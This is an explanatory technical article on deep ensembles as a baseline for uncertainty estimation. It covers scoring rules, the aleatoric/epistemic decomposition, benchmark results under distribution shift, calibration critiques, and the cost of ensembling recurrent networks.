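# Deep ensembles as an uncertainty baseline, and their cost for recurrent networks on long sequences

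## How many trained networks give an uncertainty estimate

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that share one architecture and one task but start training from different random values. Each member makes its own prediction for a new input. The average of those predictions is the forecast, and how much they differ is a measure of its uncertainty. Statisticians have long combined models to gain accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), a DeepMind paper published at NeurIPS in 2017, introduced the version now called deep ensembles, which is aimed at estimating uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still describes it as the de facto gold standard, though an ensemble of M members needs M times the computing resources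 of a single network.

In the literature survey of *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020) report that deep ensembles are considered the "most competitive alternative non-Bayesian benchmark" for uncertainty estimation. They also say that large ensembles of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, are computationally infeasible, especially for long time series. Their experiments leave ensembles out.

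### Noise and ignorance

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Training changes θ in small steps, each chosen to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the training data. A plain regression network returns only one value per input, so it might predict 14 degrees for tomorrow without indicating whether 9 degrees would be surprising.

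A network's temperature forecast may be unreliable for two reasons. The weather may be erratic at this time of year, so that even the best possible model would miss by several degrees, or the network may have trained on very few similar days. Researchers call uncertainty from noise in the data aleatoric and uncertainty about which model is right epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is an introduction to this distinction, and later surveys still rely on it. More data of the same kind reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

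Adding inputs can reduce noise that more data of the same kind cannot. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Many houses with identical entries in those two columns have different outcomes, and a million more records with the same two columns would not change that. A third column for location would explain much of the variation. Because the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of inputs, Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The split is still useful for deciding what data to collect. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) treats high aleatoric uncertainty as a reason to collect richer data, and high epistemic uncertainty in some region as a reason to collect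 more data there.

### Scoring a forecast that admits doubt

Checking an uncertainty estimate against what happened requires a prediction in the form of a probability distribution. The usual score for such a prediction is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a forecast that gave the outcome a probability of 0.9 scores 0.105, one that gave it 0.5 scores 0.693, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.6. For a continuous quantity, NLL uses a probability density instead of a probability. Densities can exceed 1, which is why published tables of NLL contain negative numbers.

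The NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster cannot expect to do better by stating anything other than the true distribution. Suppose rain falls on 70% of days like this one. A forecaster who always states probability p then has an expected NLL of

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p).$$

At p = 0.7 this comes to 0.611. Stating 0.9 raises it to 0.765, and stating 0.5 raises it to 0.693. In general, if Q is the true distribution and P the stated one, a score S (in the convention where S is a penalty) is proper when

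$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P, Q,$$

and strictly proper when only P = Q achieves equality. The NLL is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. They also point out that minimising the NLL on training data is just maximum likelihood, the most common way of fitting a distribution. One quantity can therefore be both the training loss and the exam mark.

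A single score combines several desirable properties. A model is calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p occur with frequency p in the long run. For classifiers, the usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the stated interval contains the true value. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls a method over-confident if its 90% intervals contain the truth less than 90% of the time, and under-confident if they contain it more often.

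Neither calibration nor coverage is enough alone. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. They lack sharpness, which is the narrowness of the forecast. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the aim of probabilistic forecasting is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated, and a proper scoring rule combines both in one number. Coverage can be raised to 100% by making the intervals wide enough. Averages can also hide local failures, as *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) points out. If 90% intervals contain the truth in all of the easy half of cases and in 80% of the hard half, their overall coverage is 90%, but their coverage is too low on the hard cases, where people most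 need them.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, caused for example by a new hospital, a new sensor or a recession. A calibrated model can lose its calibration under shift without any outward sign, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their networks on inputs from unfamiliar classes as well as on held-out data from familiar ones. They wanted the predicted uncertainty to be higher on the unfamiliar classes.

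### What "non-Bayesian" leaves out

An inference method is Bayesian if it treats the parameters themselves as uncertain quantities and updates beliefs about them by the rules of probability. One begins with a prior distribution p(θ), which states how plausible each setting of the parameters is before any data arrive. The training data D turn the prior into a posterior p(θ | D), proportional to the prior times the probability that θ gives to the data. A prediction then averages over every possible network, each weighted by its posterior probability:

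$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta .$$

A broad posterior represents epistemic uncertainty because it contains many networks that fit the data but disagree elsewhere. Nobody can compute the integral over the posterior exactly for real networks, so Bayesian deep learning consists largely of ways to approximate it. Of the popular methods, Monte Carlo dropout needs the least computation. It makes repeated predictions from one trained network, switching off random units each time, and uses the variation among the predictions as the uncertainty estimate. Deep ensembles, introduced in 2017, have no prior or posterior. Their inventors presented them as a non-Bayesian alternative, though other researchers have since interpreted them as a rough approximation of the same integral.

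### Networks with a memory

A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes a sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_T, where T is the sequence length. At step t it combines the current input with a hidden state, a vector of numbers that carries forward whatever the network has retained from earlier steps:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t; \theta).$$

The network then computes its output from the state h_t. It uses the same parameters θ at every step, so their number doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. Training on a longer sequence takes more computation, because it has to trace the effect of θ back through all the steps. The LSTM and the GRU, the common varieties of recurrent network, add gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each update.

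The length T varies widely between applications. Alaa and van der Schaar used intensive-care records with one step per day and at most ten steps per stay, and their network predicted each patient's white blood cell count for the next day. An hourly record of electricity demand has T = 8,760 after one year.

For sequences, intervals can also have the right coverage on average but too little at some steps. Suppose 90% intervals contain the true value 100% of the time during a patient's first five days and 80% of the time during the next five. Average coverage is 90%, but a doctor making a decision about day eight has an interval with only 80% coverage. Alaa and van der Schaar therefore require the interval at every step t and for every forecast horizon to contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated error rate. They call this time-dependent coverage.

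### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start with how to set up a single network. For regression, the network has two outputs instead of one, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which together define a Gaussian distribution for the answer. To keep the variance positive, they pass the second output through log(1 + eᶻ) and add a small constant such as 10⁻⁶. Classification needs no new output because a standard classifier already produces a probability for each class. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is already the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

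The regression network trains on the Gaussian NLL. For one training example (x, y) this is

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

As the variance increases, the first term of the loss grows and the second shrinks. Take a prediction that misses by 3. With σ² = 1 the loss (leaving out the constant) is 4.5, all of it from the second term. With σ² = 9 it falls to 1.60, and with σ² = 100 it rises to 2.35 because the first term is larger. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Over many training examples with similar x, the best variance the network can output is their typical squared error, which is an estimate of the noise there. This estimate is the aleatoric part of the recipe's uncertainty, and the noise level may differ from one input to the next.

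A known weakness of the loss is that its slope with respect to the mean, (μ − y)/σ², shrinks as the predicted variance grows. For the same error, the slope is a hundredth as large when the predicted variance is 100 as when it is 1. Regions that the network fits badly early on can therefore acquire a large variance and stay badly fitted. Gillis and Trappenberg describe reweighted versions of the loss that correct for this.

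When several networks are trained on squared error without a variance output, the variance among their predictions measures only uncertainty about the average outcome. If every network learns that average well, their predictions will be close together, however widely individual outcomes scatter around it. People nevertheless often use this variance as the whole uncertainty estimate. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks on a dataset of songs and their release years, the resulting 80% intervals contained 20% of the true values. On the Boston housing data, the same method gave an NLL of 17.28, compared with 2.55 for one network with a variance output.

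A deep ensemble consists of M copies of the network, each trained separately from its own random initial parameters, with the training data split into small batches and shuffled differently for each copy. The recommended default is M = 5. The members differ only in their starting parameters and data order, which is enough because the loss of a neural network has many local minima, and different starts tend to end in different ones. Two such members may fit the training data about equally well and still give different answers far from it. On a toy problem with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, the variance output improved the uncertainty estimate, and averaging five networks improved it again, most visibly away from the training points.

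Heiss and colleagues state that the members are independent given the dataset, but dependent when the dataset itself is treated as random. All the members trained on the same examples, so misleading examples affect them all.

An optional step is adversarial training. For each training example one computes which small change to the input would raise the loss most, and adds the altered input to the batch with the old label:

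$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The suggested ε is 1% of the range of each input dimension. The step makes predictions change smoothly near the training data. According to the paper, it helps on some datasets for some metrics but isn't strictly necessary.

Every member trains on the full dataset. This deserves emphasis, because an older and better-known kind of ensemble does otherwise. In a bagged ensemble each member trains on its own random resample, made by drawing N examples with replacement from the N available. The chance that a given example turns up at least once is

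$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632,$$

so an average member of a bagged ensemble trains on about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging suits methods that return the same model whenever they get the same data, since resampling is then the only way to make the members differ. Neural networks already differ through their random starts, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues kept all the data for each member after bagging made their results worse. When Alaa and van der Schaar describe deep ensembles as models retrained on sub-samples of the data, they are describing something closer to the bagged variety.

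*CLEAR* (2025) notes that people often use the name "deep ensemble" for any group of networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty, whereas the 2017 method estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Anyone comparing published results has to check which one the experimenters ran, because the difference can affect the results a lot, as the song data show.

### From M predictions to one

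At prediction time the members get equal weight, and the ensemble's forecast is the average of their distributions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x).$$

On any example, the NLL of this average, a mixture, is never higher than the average of the members' own NLLs, because the negative logarithm is convex. It may well be higher than the best member's NLL, but one rarely knows in advance which member will be best.

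For regression the mixture consists of M Gaussian curves laid over one another. To make intervals easy to compute, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\sigma_m^2(x) + \mu_m^2(x)\big) - \mu_*^2(x).$$

A little rearrangement shows what the variance contains:

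$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\mu_m(x) - \mu_*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the average of the noise levels that the members predict. The epistemic part is the spread of their means.

Suppose five members output the means 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, each with variance 1. The ensemble mean is 10. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average to 2, so the epistemic variance is 2. The aleatoric variance is 1, so the total is 3. The other formula gives the same total, since the squares of the means average to 102, adding 1 gives 103, and subtracting 10² leaves 3. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the mean, from about 7.2 to 12.8. The member with mean 8 would give an interval of 6.4 to 9.6 on its own, and the member with mean 12 would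 give 10.4 to 13.6. These two intervals don't overlap, but someone who had trained only one of the two networks would not have known that.

Combining the members' predictions into a single Gaussian is convenient but can mislead. If half the members predict 0 and the other half 10, each with variance 1, the mixture of their predictions has peaks at 0 and 10. The combined Gaussian has mean 5 and variance 26, so its most likely value is very improbable under every member.

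For classification the members' class probabilities go into the average, and the measure of uncertainty is usually entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, where the sum runs over the classes c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The decomposition mirrors the one for variance. Writing p̄ for the average and p_m for the output of member m,

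$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{MI}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much one would learn about the label, on average, from being told which member is right. It is zero when all members output the same probabilities.

Four members answering a yes-or-no question could all output 0.5 for yes, or they could output 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the averaged forecast alone is not enough to distinguish them. But the entropy of each member's output differs, at 0.693 in the first case and 0.325 in the second.

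| Members' probability of "yes" | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

Heiss and colleagues compare the unanimous case to several doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and the divided case to doctors whose diagnoses flatly contradict each other. A patient would respond differently to each. The divided case also shows how averaging can lower the NLL. If the answer turns out to be yes, the members' NLLs average 1.20, while the mixture's NLL is 0.69. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ranked test images by a closely related measure of disagreement, which equals M times the mutual information.

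In the bottom row of the table, the members also differ on which answer is likelier, but the mutual information is only 0.02 nats because each member assigns nearly equal probabilities to the answers. Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that mutual information can understate how much members differ when their forecasts are diffuse but distinct. For this reason, some researchers prefer measures that compare the members pair by pair.

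A deeper problem is that the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" terms in these formulas are computed only from the members at hand, whereas we want to know how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited further data. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the formulas only estimate that quantity, sometimes very poorly. When all four members output 0.5, the outcome may really be as random as a coin toss. The networks may also have learned nothing about inputs of this type and defaulted to even odds, in which case more data would settle the matter. The decomposition counts all 0.693 nats as aleatoric in both cases, because the spread between members can't reveal ignorance that leads them all to the same answer.

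The formulas also add the noise and epistemic parts one for one, without guaranteeing that they are in the right proportion. Heiss and colleagues explain that networks held too tightly to simple functions during training usually overestimate the noise and underestimate the epistemic part, and that no single correction factor on the total can fix both errors. They instead fit two constants on held-out data, one to rescale each member's own confidence and one to rescale the disagreement between members. In their text-classification tests, five members corrected this way could score better than as many as fifty with a single correction.

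Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the members' means behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, a variance computed from five of them would have a standard error of √(2/4), or about 71% of the true variance. Reducing that to 20% takes about fifty members. Dividing by M, as the formula above does, also makes the epistemic part too small on average, by a fifth when M = 5. Dividing by M − 1 instead would change the 2 in the worked example to 2.5. A rough estimate does little harm when noise makes up most of the total variance, but it may not be good enough when a decision depends on whether the model can handle the input.

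The same method works for an RNN without change. Each member keeps its own parameters and hidden state and outputs a mean and a variance at every step, and the formulas apply to each step separately. The ensemble requires M complete training runs, each with computation that grows with T, and M passes through the sequence for every prediction. The runs are independent, so five machines can train five networks in the time one machine needs to train one, although the total computation is still five times as large. Whether that is feasible depends heavily on M. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five. Alaa and van der Schaar object to "large ensembles" without specifying a size.

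## The case for deep ensembles as the baseline to beat

Training a network five or ten times makes sense only if the uncertainty estimates are better than those from one run. The case for deep ensembles rests mostly on experiments, and no theorem guarantees that an ensemble's 90% intervals will contain the truth 90% of the time. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues claimed that a simple recipe had matched or beaten approximate Bayesian methods in their tests. Later work has tested the recipe on larger networks and on data unlike the training data, and has compared it with newer methods.

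### The 2017 experiments

The regression tests used ten public datasets and a protocol that other researchers had already applied to two Bayesian methods, Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation. The latter keeps a distribution over every parameter and updates it during training. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 on the two largest datasets). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks per ensemble and repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of most datasets. They took the scores for the two Bayesian methods from those methods' original papers.

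The ensemble had the lowest average NLL on eight of the ten datasets. Dropout was ahead on the other two, concrete strength and wine quality, by margins well inside the error bars. However, dropout had the lower root-mean-square error on eight datasets, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute to training the ensemble on NLL instead of squared error. Results in their appendix partly support this explanation. Five networks trained on squared error had an error of 5.73 on the concrete data and 1.61 on the energy data, against 6.03 and 2.09 for the ensemble trained on NLL. On the yacht data, though, training on squared error gave a higher error (2.78 against 1.58).

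The appendix also has scores for one network with a variance output, so readers can see how much of the gain came from using five networks.

| Dataset (NLL, lower is better) | Probabilistic backpropagation | MC dropout | One network with variance output | Five such networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
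| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.73 | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

The largest improvement over dropout was on the naval data, where a single network did just as well as the ensemble. On the energy data, a single network achieved 0.38 of the 0.61 improvement. On Boston housing, a single network did worse than dropout, and adding the other four members put the ensemble ahead. On concrete, adding them closed most of the gap, but the ensemble was still worse than dropout. The regression results are therefore good evidence for the whole recipe but weaker evidence for ensembling itself, which requires five training runs.

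The classification tests are better evidence for using several members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and then tested them on letters (NotMNIST). A digit classifier has no right answer for a letter, so ideally it would spread its probability evenly over all ten digits, for an entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. As M grew, the ensemble's entropy on letters rose much faster than that of dropout with the same number of passes, and dropout gave some letters an entropy near zero. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks trained on photographed house numbers and tested on pictures of animals and vehicles showed the same pattern. All these results are histograms and curves without a summary score, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

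In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the NLL fell as M increased. One network had an error rate of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959. Two networks lowered the NLL to 0.867, five to 0.809 and ten to 0.789, so five gave 88% of the improvement that ten did. The test included no rival method because of the computing cost.

### Seven methods under shift

Since calibration can fail under distribution shift, a comparison on ordinary test data may pick the wrong winner. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison on shifted data. Alaa and van der Schaar cite it for the standing of deep ensembles. The seven methods were:

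- a single ordinary network;
- the same network with temperature scaling, which adjusts its overall confidence using held-out data;
- Monte Carlo dropout;
- dropout in the last layer only;
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a variance for every parameter;
- SVI in the last layer only;
- a deep ensemble with M = 10.

For images, they used CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet, with residual networks of 20 and 50 layers. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and added noise, at five intensities each, making 80 shifted versions of each test set. For tabular data, they used 37 million records from the advertising company Criteo, where the task is to predict whether someone clicks on an ad. They shifted this data by replacing categorical entries with random ones at an adjustable rate. They tuned each method's settings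 separately, except on ImageNet.

The table gives the median score over all the shifted versions of each test set. ECE is the expected calibration error.

| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet ECE | Criteo NLL | Criteo ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 0.127 | 2.912 | 0.102 | 0.788 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.049 | 2.837 | 0.072 | 0.829 | 0.113 |
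| MC dropout | 0.771 | 0.034 | 3.046 | 0.043 | 0.577 | 0.085 |
| Last-layer dropout | 1.086 | 0.136 | 2.858 | 0.071 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| SVI | 0.823 | 0.064 | not run | not run | 7.479 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer SVI | 1.158 | 0.135 | 3.504 | 0.106 | 0.633 | 0.127 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.653 | 0.037 | 2.446 | 0.032 | 0.552 | 0.100 |

The ensemble has the lowest NLL on all three datasets, but the lowest calibration error only on ImageNet. Dropout's calibration error is slightly lower on CIFAR-10 and clearly lower on Criteo. On images, the ensemble's calibration advantage grows as the distortion gets worse. Across the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, the 75th percentile of calibration error is 0.110 for the ensemble, 0.174 for dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling. On ImageNet, the figures are 0.053, 0.109 and 0.129.

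Ensembles weren't the best method on every test. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, SVI was less accurate on clean images but by far the most robust under strong shift. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking on MNIST did not carry over to the other datasets, and they could not get SVI to work well on ImageNet or on LSTMs. On Criteo, dropout overtook the ensemble on the Brier score, another proper scoring rule, once more than 60% of the categorical entries were random. Even where the ensemble came first, it could still do poorly. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed sixty unknown classes with ten known ones, fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

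The ensemble had no advantage in the number of predictions averaged, with ten per image against 128 for dropout and SVI. Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did better because it had more parameters. They doubled the filters in the single and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 and saw no gain in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the parameters, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many, so this check doesn't show how a single network as large as the whole ensemble would do. The researchers also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10. Larger ensembles did better, but five members gave most of the benefit.

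### Ten LSTMs on newsgroup posts

One task in this benchmark used recurrent networks. Ovadia and colleagues trained LSTMs to sort posts from online discussion groups (the 20 Newsgroups dataset) by topic. They trained on ten of the twenty topics, used posts on the other ten as shifted data, and used sentences from an unrelated language corpus as completely unfamiliar data. They cut longer texts to 250 words and padded shorter ones to that length with zeros. Each LSTM had one layer with 32 units, and a single LSTM classified 95.5% of ordinary test posts correctly.

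When the test data included shifted or unfamiliar text, the confident predictions of the ten-LSTM ensemble were significantly more accurate than those of every other method. The ensemble was also the only method with consistently higher entropy on the shifted posts than on ordinary ones. The last-layer methods did worse than a single plain network, making more confident errors. The results are again curves and histograms without scores. The ensemble also had more samples this time, since the dropout and last-layer methods averaged only five predictions per text.

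This experiment shows that ensembling a recurrent network at this scale was practical in 2019. The study, which Alaa and van der Schaar cite, had already trained ten LSTMs on sequences of 250 steps, 25 times the length of the longest hospital record in their experiments. It doesn't refute their claim that large ensembles of recurrent networks are infeasible, because the LSTMs had only 32 units each, 250 steps is short next to a year of hourly readings, and classifying a whole text requires one output, while forecasting requires one at every step.

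### Street scenes

In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on two driving tasks, depth completion and semantic segmentation. Depth completion means estimating the distance to every point in a scene from incomplete measurements, and semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They trained only on synthetic scenes and evaluated on real ones, which is a much more natural shift than added blur. They measured calibration and whether the most uncertain pixels had the largest errors. Ensembling consistently did better than dropout.

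Gillis and Trappenberg cite this comparison and the one by Ovadia and colleagues as independent benchmarks that establish the method as the gold standard. Only the driving study is strictly independent, because Balaji Lakshminarayanan, the first author of the 2017 paper, also co-wrote the Google benchmark. The driving study's agreement with the Google benchmark is therefore reassuring.

### Why separate starts help

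Deep ensembles rely on different random starts ending in different solutions. The usual explanation of why this gives better uncertainty estimates comes from *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019). It depends on distinguishing distance in weight space, which is how much two networks' parameters differ, from distance in function space, which is how much their predictions differ. Networks can be far apart in weight space and still be close in function space. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes many parameters but no predictions.

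Fort and colleagues followed networks through training and found that different random starts led to separate solutions, or modes, in function space as well as in weight space. They also sampled around single trained networks, using Monte Carlo dropout, weight averaging and several Gaussian approximations. The samples could lie quite far from the original network in weight space, but their predictions stayed similar. An uncertainty estimate based on such samples therefore doesn't account for the other solutions that training could have reached.

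Perturbing a network's parameters more makes the sampled networks disagree more, but it also makes them less accurate. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against diversity, which is how much a network's predictions differ from those of a reference network. Independently trained networks reached combinations of accuracy and diversity that the variational Bayesian methods they tested did not.

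A short identity shows why the combination matters. For a regression ensemble with members' predictions μ_m, average μ_* and true value y,

$$(\mu_* - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2 .$$

The squared error of an ensemble's mean prediction equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. For the same average member error, an ensemble is therefore more accurate when its members disagree more. For example, if five members predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 and the true value is 11, their squared errors average 3 and the variance of their predictions is 2, so the ensemble's squared error is 1.

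The same identity shows the limits of the explanation. If the truth is 20, the members' squared errors average 102, the spread is still 2, and the ensemble's squared error is 100. Random starts can reveal where the data allow networks of this kind to give different answers, but not an error that all such networks share.

### How much of the lead is calibration

A sceptic can accept every score above and still object to what the methods were competing on. Neural networks are often overconfident. Averaging several of them lowers their confidence wherever they disagree, and that alone improves the NLL and the calibration error. Temperature scaling does something similar for almost nothing. It divides the raw class scores z_c by one number T, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities:

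$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature T above 1 makes the network less confident without changing which class it ranks first. If fitting this one number gives most of the improvement in calibration, training four more networks is a poor use of compute.

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha and colleagues (2020) showed that many common scores, including the NLL, can rank methods misleadingly on ordinary test data when the methods have not all been calibrated the same way. They compare methods by log-likelihood after temperature scaling, which they call "a must for a fair evaluation."

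In Ovadia and colleagues' results under shift, temperature scaling alone closed 87% of the gap in median calibration error between the single network and the ensemble on CIFAR-10, and 53% of the gap in NLL. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, it closed 43% and 16%. On Criteo it made both scores worse, because a correction fitted on familiar data need not suit unfamiliar data. These results suggest that the objection explains much of the ensemble's calibration advantage on CIFAR-10 but little of its NLL advantage on ImageNet.

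Ashukha and colleagues' fairer comparison also favoured independent training. They gave each method a "deep ensemble equivalent" score, the number of independently trained networks needed to match it. Most of the popular techniques averaged dozens of samples but matched only a few independently trained networks. They thought researchers had overlooked test-time augmentation, which averages one network's predictions over altered copies of the input.

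Ensembling can itself spoil calibration by making the averaged predictions underconfident. Suppose three perfectly calibrated members answer yes-or-no questions, each always with 90% confidence and each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When all three agree, their average confidence is 90%, but they are right 99.9% of the time. When they split two to one, the average confidence in the majority answer is 63%, but that answer is right 90% of the time. Overall, the ensemble is right on 97.2% of questions with an average confidence of 83%. Real members make correlated errors, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it is still towards underconfidence.

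Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembles do not necessarily improve calibration when training sets are small. They propose averaging the members' predictions first, then applying temperature scaling to the result. In their simulations, this could halve the expected calibration error compared with a standard deep ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg add that naively combining ensembles with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) can also harm calibration. An uncorrected ensemble may therefore be too easy to beat as a baseline.

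### Tampering with the uncertainty

Blur, noise and synthetic scenes are accidental shifts, but an attacker could choose a change to the input that alters the confidence without changing the predicted label. The construction of an ensemble doesn't rule this out, because the label depends only on which class has the highest average probability. If the average for "yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the label stays the same while the entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.199 nats.

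An attacker who has the members' parameters can look for such a change with the same calculation that the 2017 recipe uses for its optional adversarial training. Replacing the loss with the entropy of the averaged forecast H(p̄) gives

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, H(\bar p(x))\big),$$

and the attacker keeps the altered input only if the label is unchanged. A plus sign would make the ensemble look unsure about an easy case. The attack has to move the average of all the members, so each step takes M gradient calculations instead of one, which is not much of an obstacle when M is five. How small ε can be before the attack fails is something one has to measure for each ensemble. Good scores on blurred photographs say little about it, because blur doesn't search for the ensemble's weak points.

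### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent head-to-head tests are less one-sided than the early ones, and ensembles lose some of them. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) compares methods for modelling the forces between atoms. The ensemble's calibration error was 0.10 with plenty of data and 0.20 with a smaller, less complete dataset, while the error of the best alternative, labelled RAD, stayed at 0.05 to 0.06. Another alternative, LRT, did worse than the ensemble in both conditions (0.13 and 0.27), so the result favours RAD rather than Bayesian methods in general.

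The clearest example of a deep ensemble losing to another method is in Chavare (2026), *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*. A surrogate is a network that imitates a slow physical simulation, here of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. Chavare trained on 85 simulations that differed only in the thickness of two steel parts, and tested on five more by following one point on the beam through 101 time steps. The ten ensemble members had an average error of 2.89%, against 4.50% for a dropout network that learned its own dropout rates. But the ensemble's intervals, two standard deviations either side of the mean, contained the true position only 42% of the time, when they should have contained it about 95% of the time. The dropout network's intervals were nearly twice as wide and always contained it.

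Nine of the ten members had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. On two of the five test runs, they agreed so closely that the interval was only 2.4 to 3.7 mm wide. It contained the true value about 5% of the time, because the members were all wrong in the same direction and the spread of their predictions can't detect an error they share. On the other three runs, coverage was around 66%, because the tenth member had trained badly and its stray predictions widened the interval.

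Five test runs and one point on a beam are not much evidence. This was also not the full 2017 recipe, because the members had no variance output. That probably mattered, since the nine good members had training errors of about 2.2%, nearly as large as their test errors, and a variance output could have learned from the training errors.

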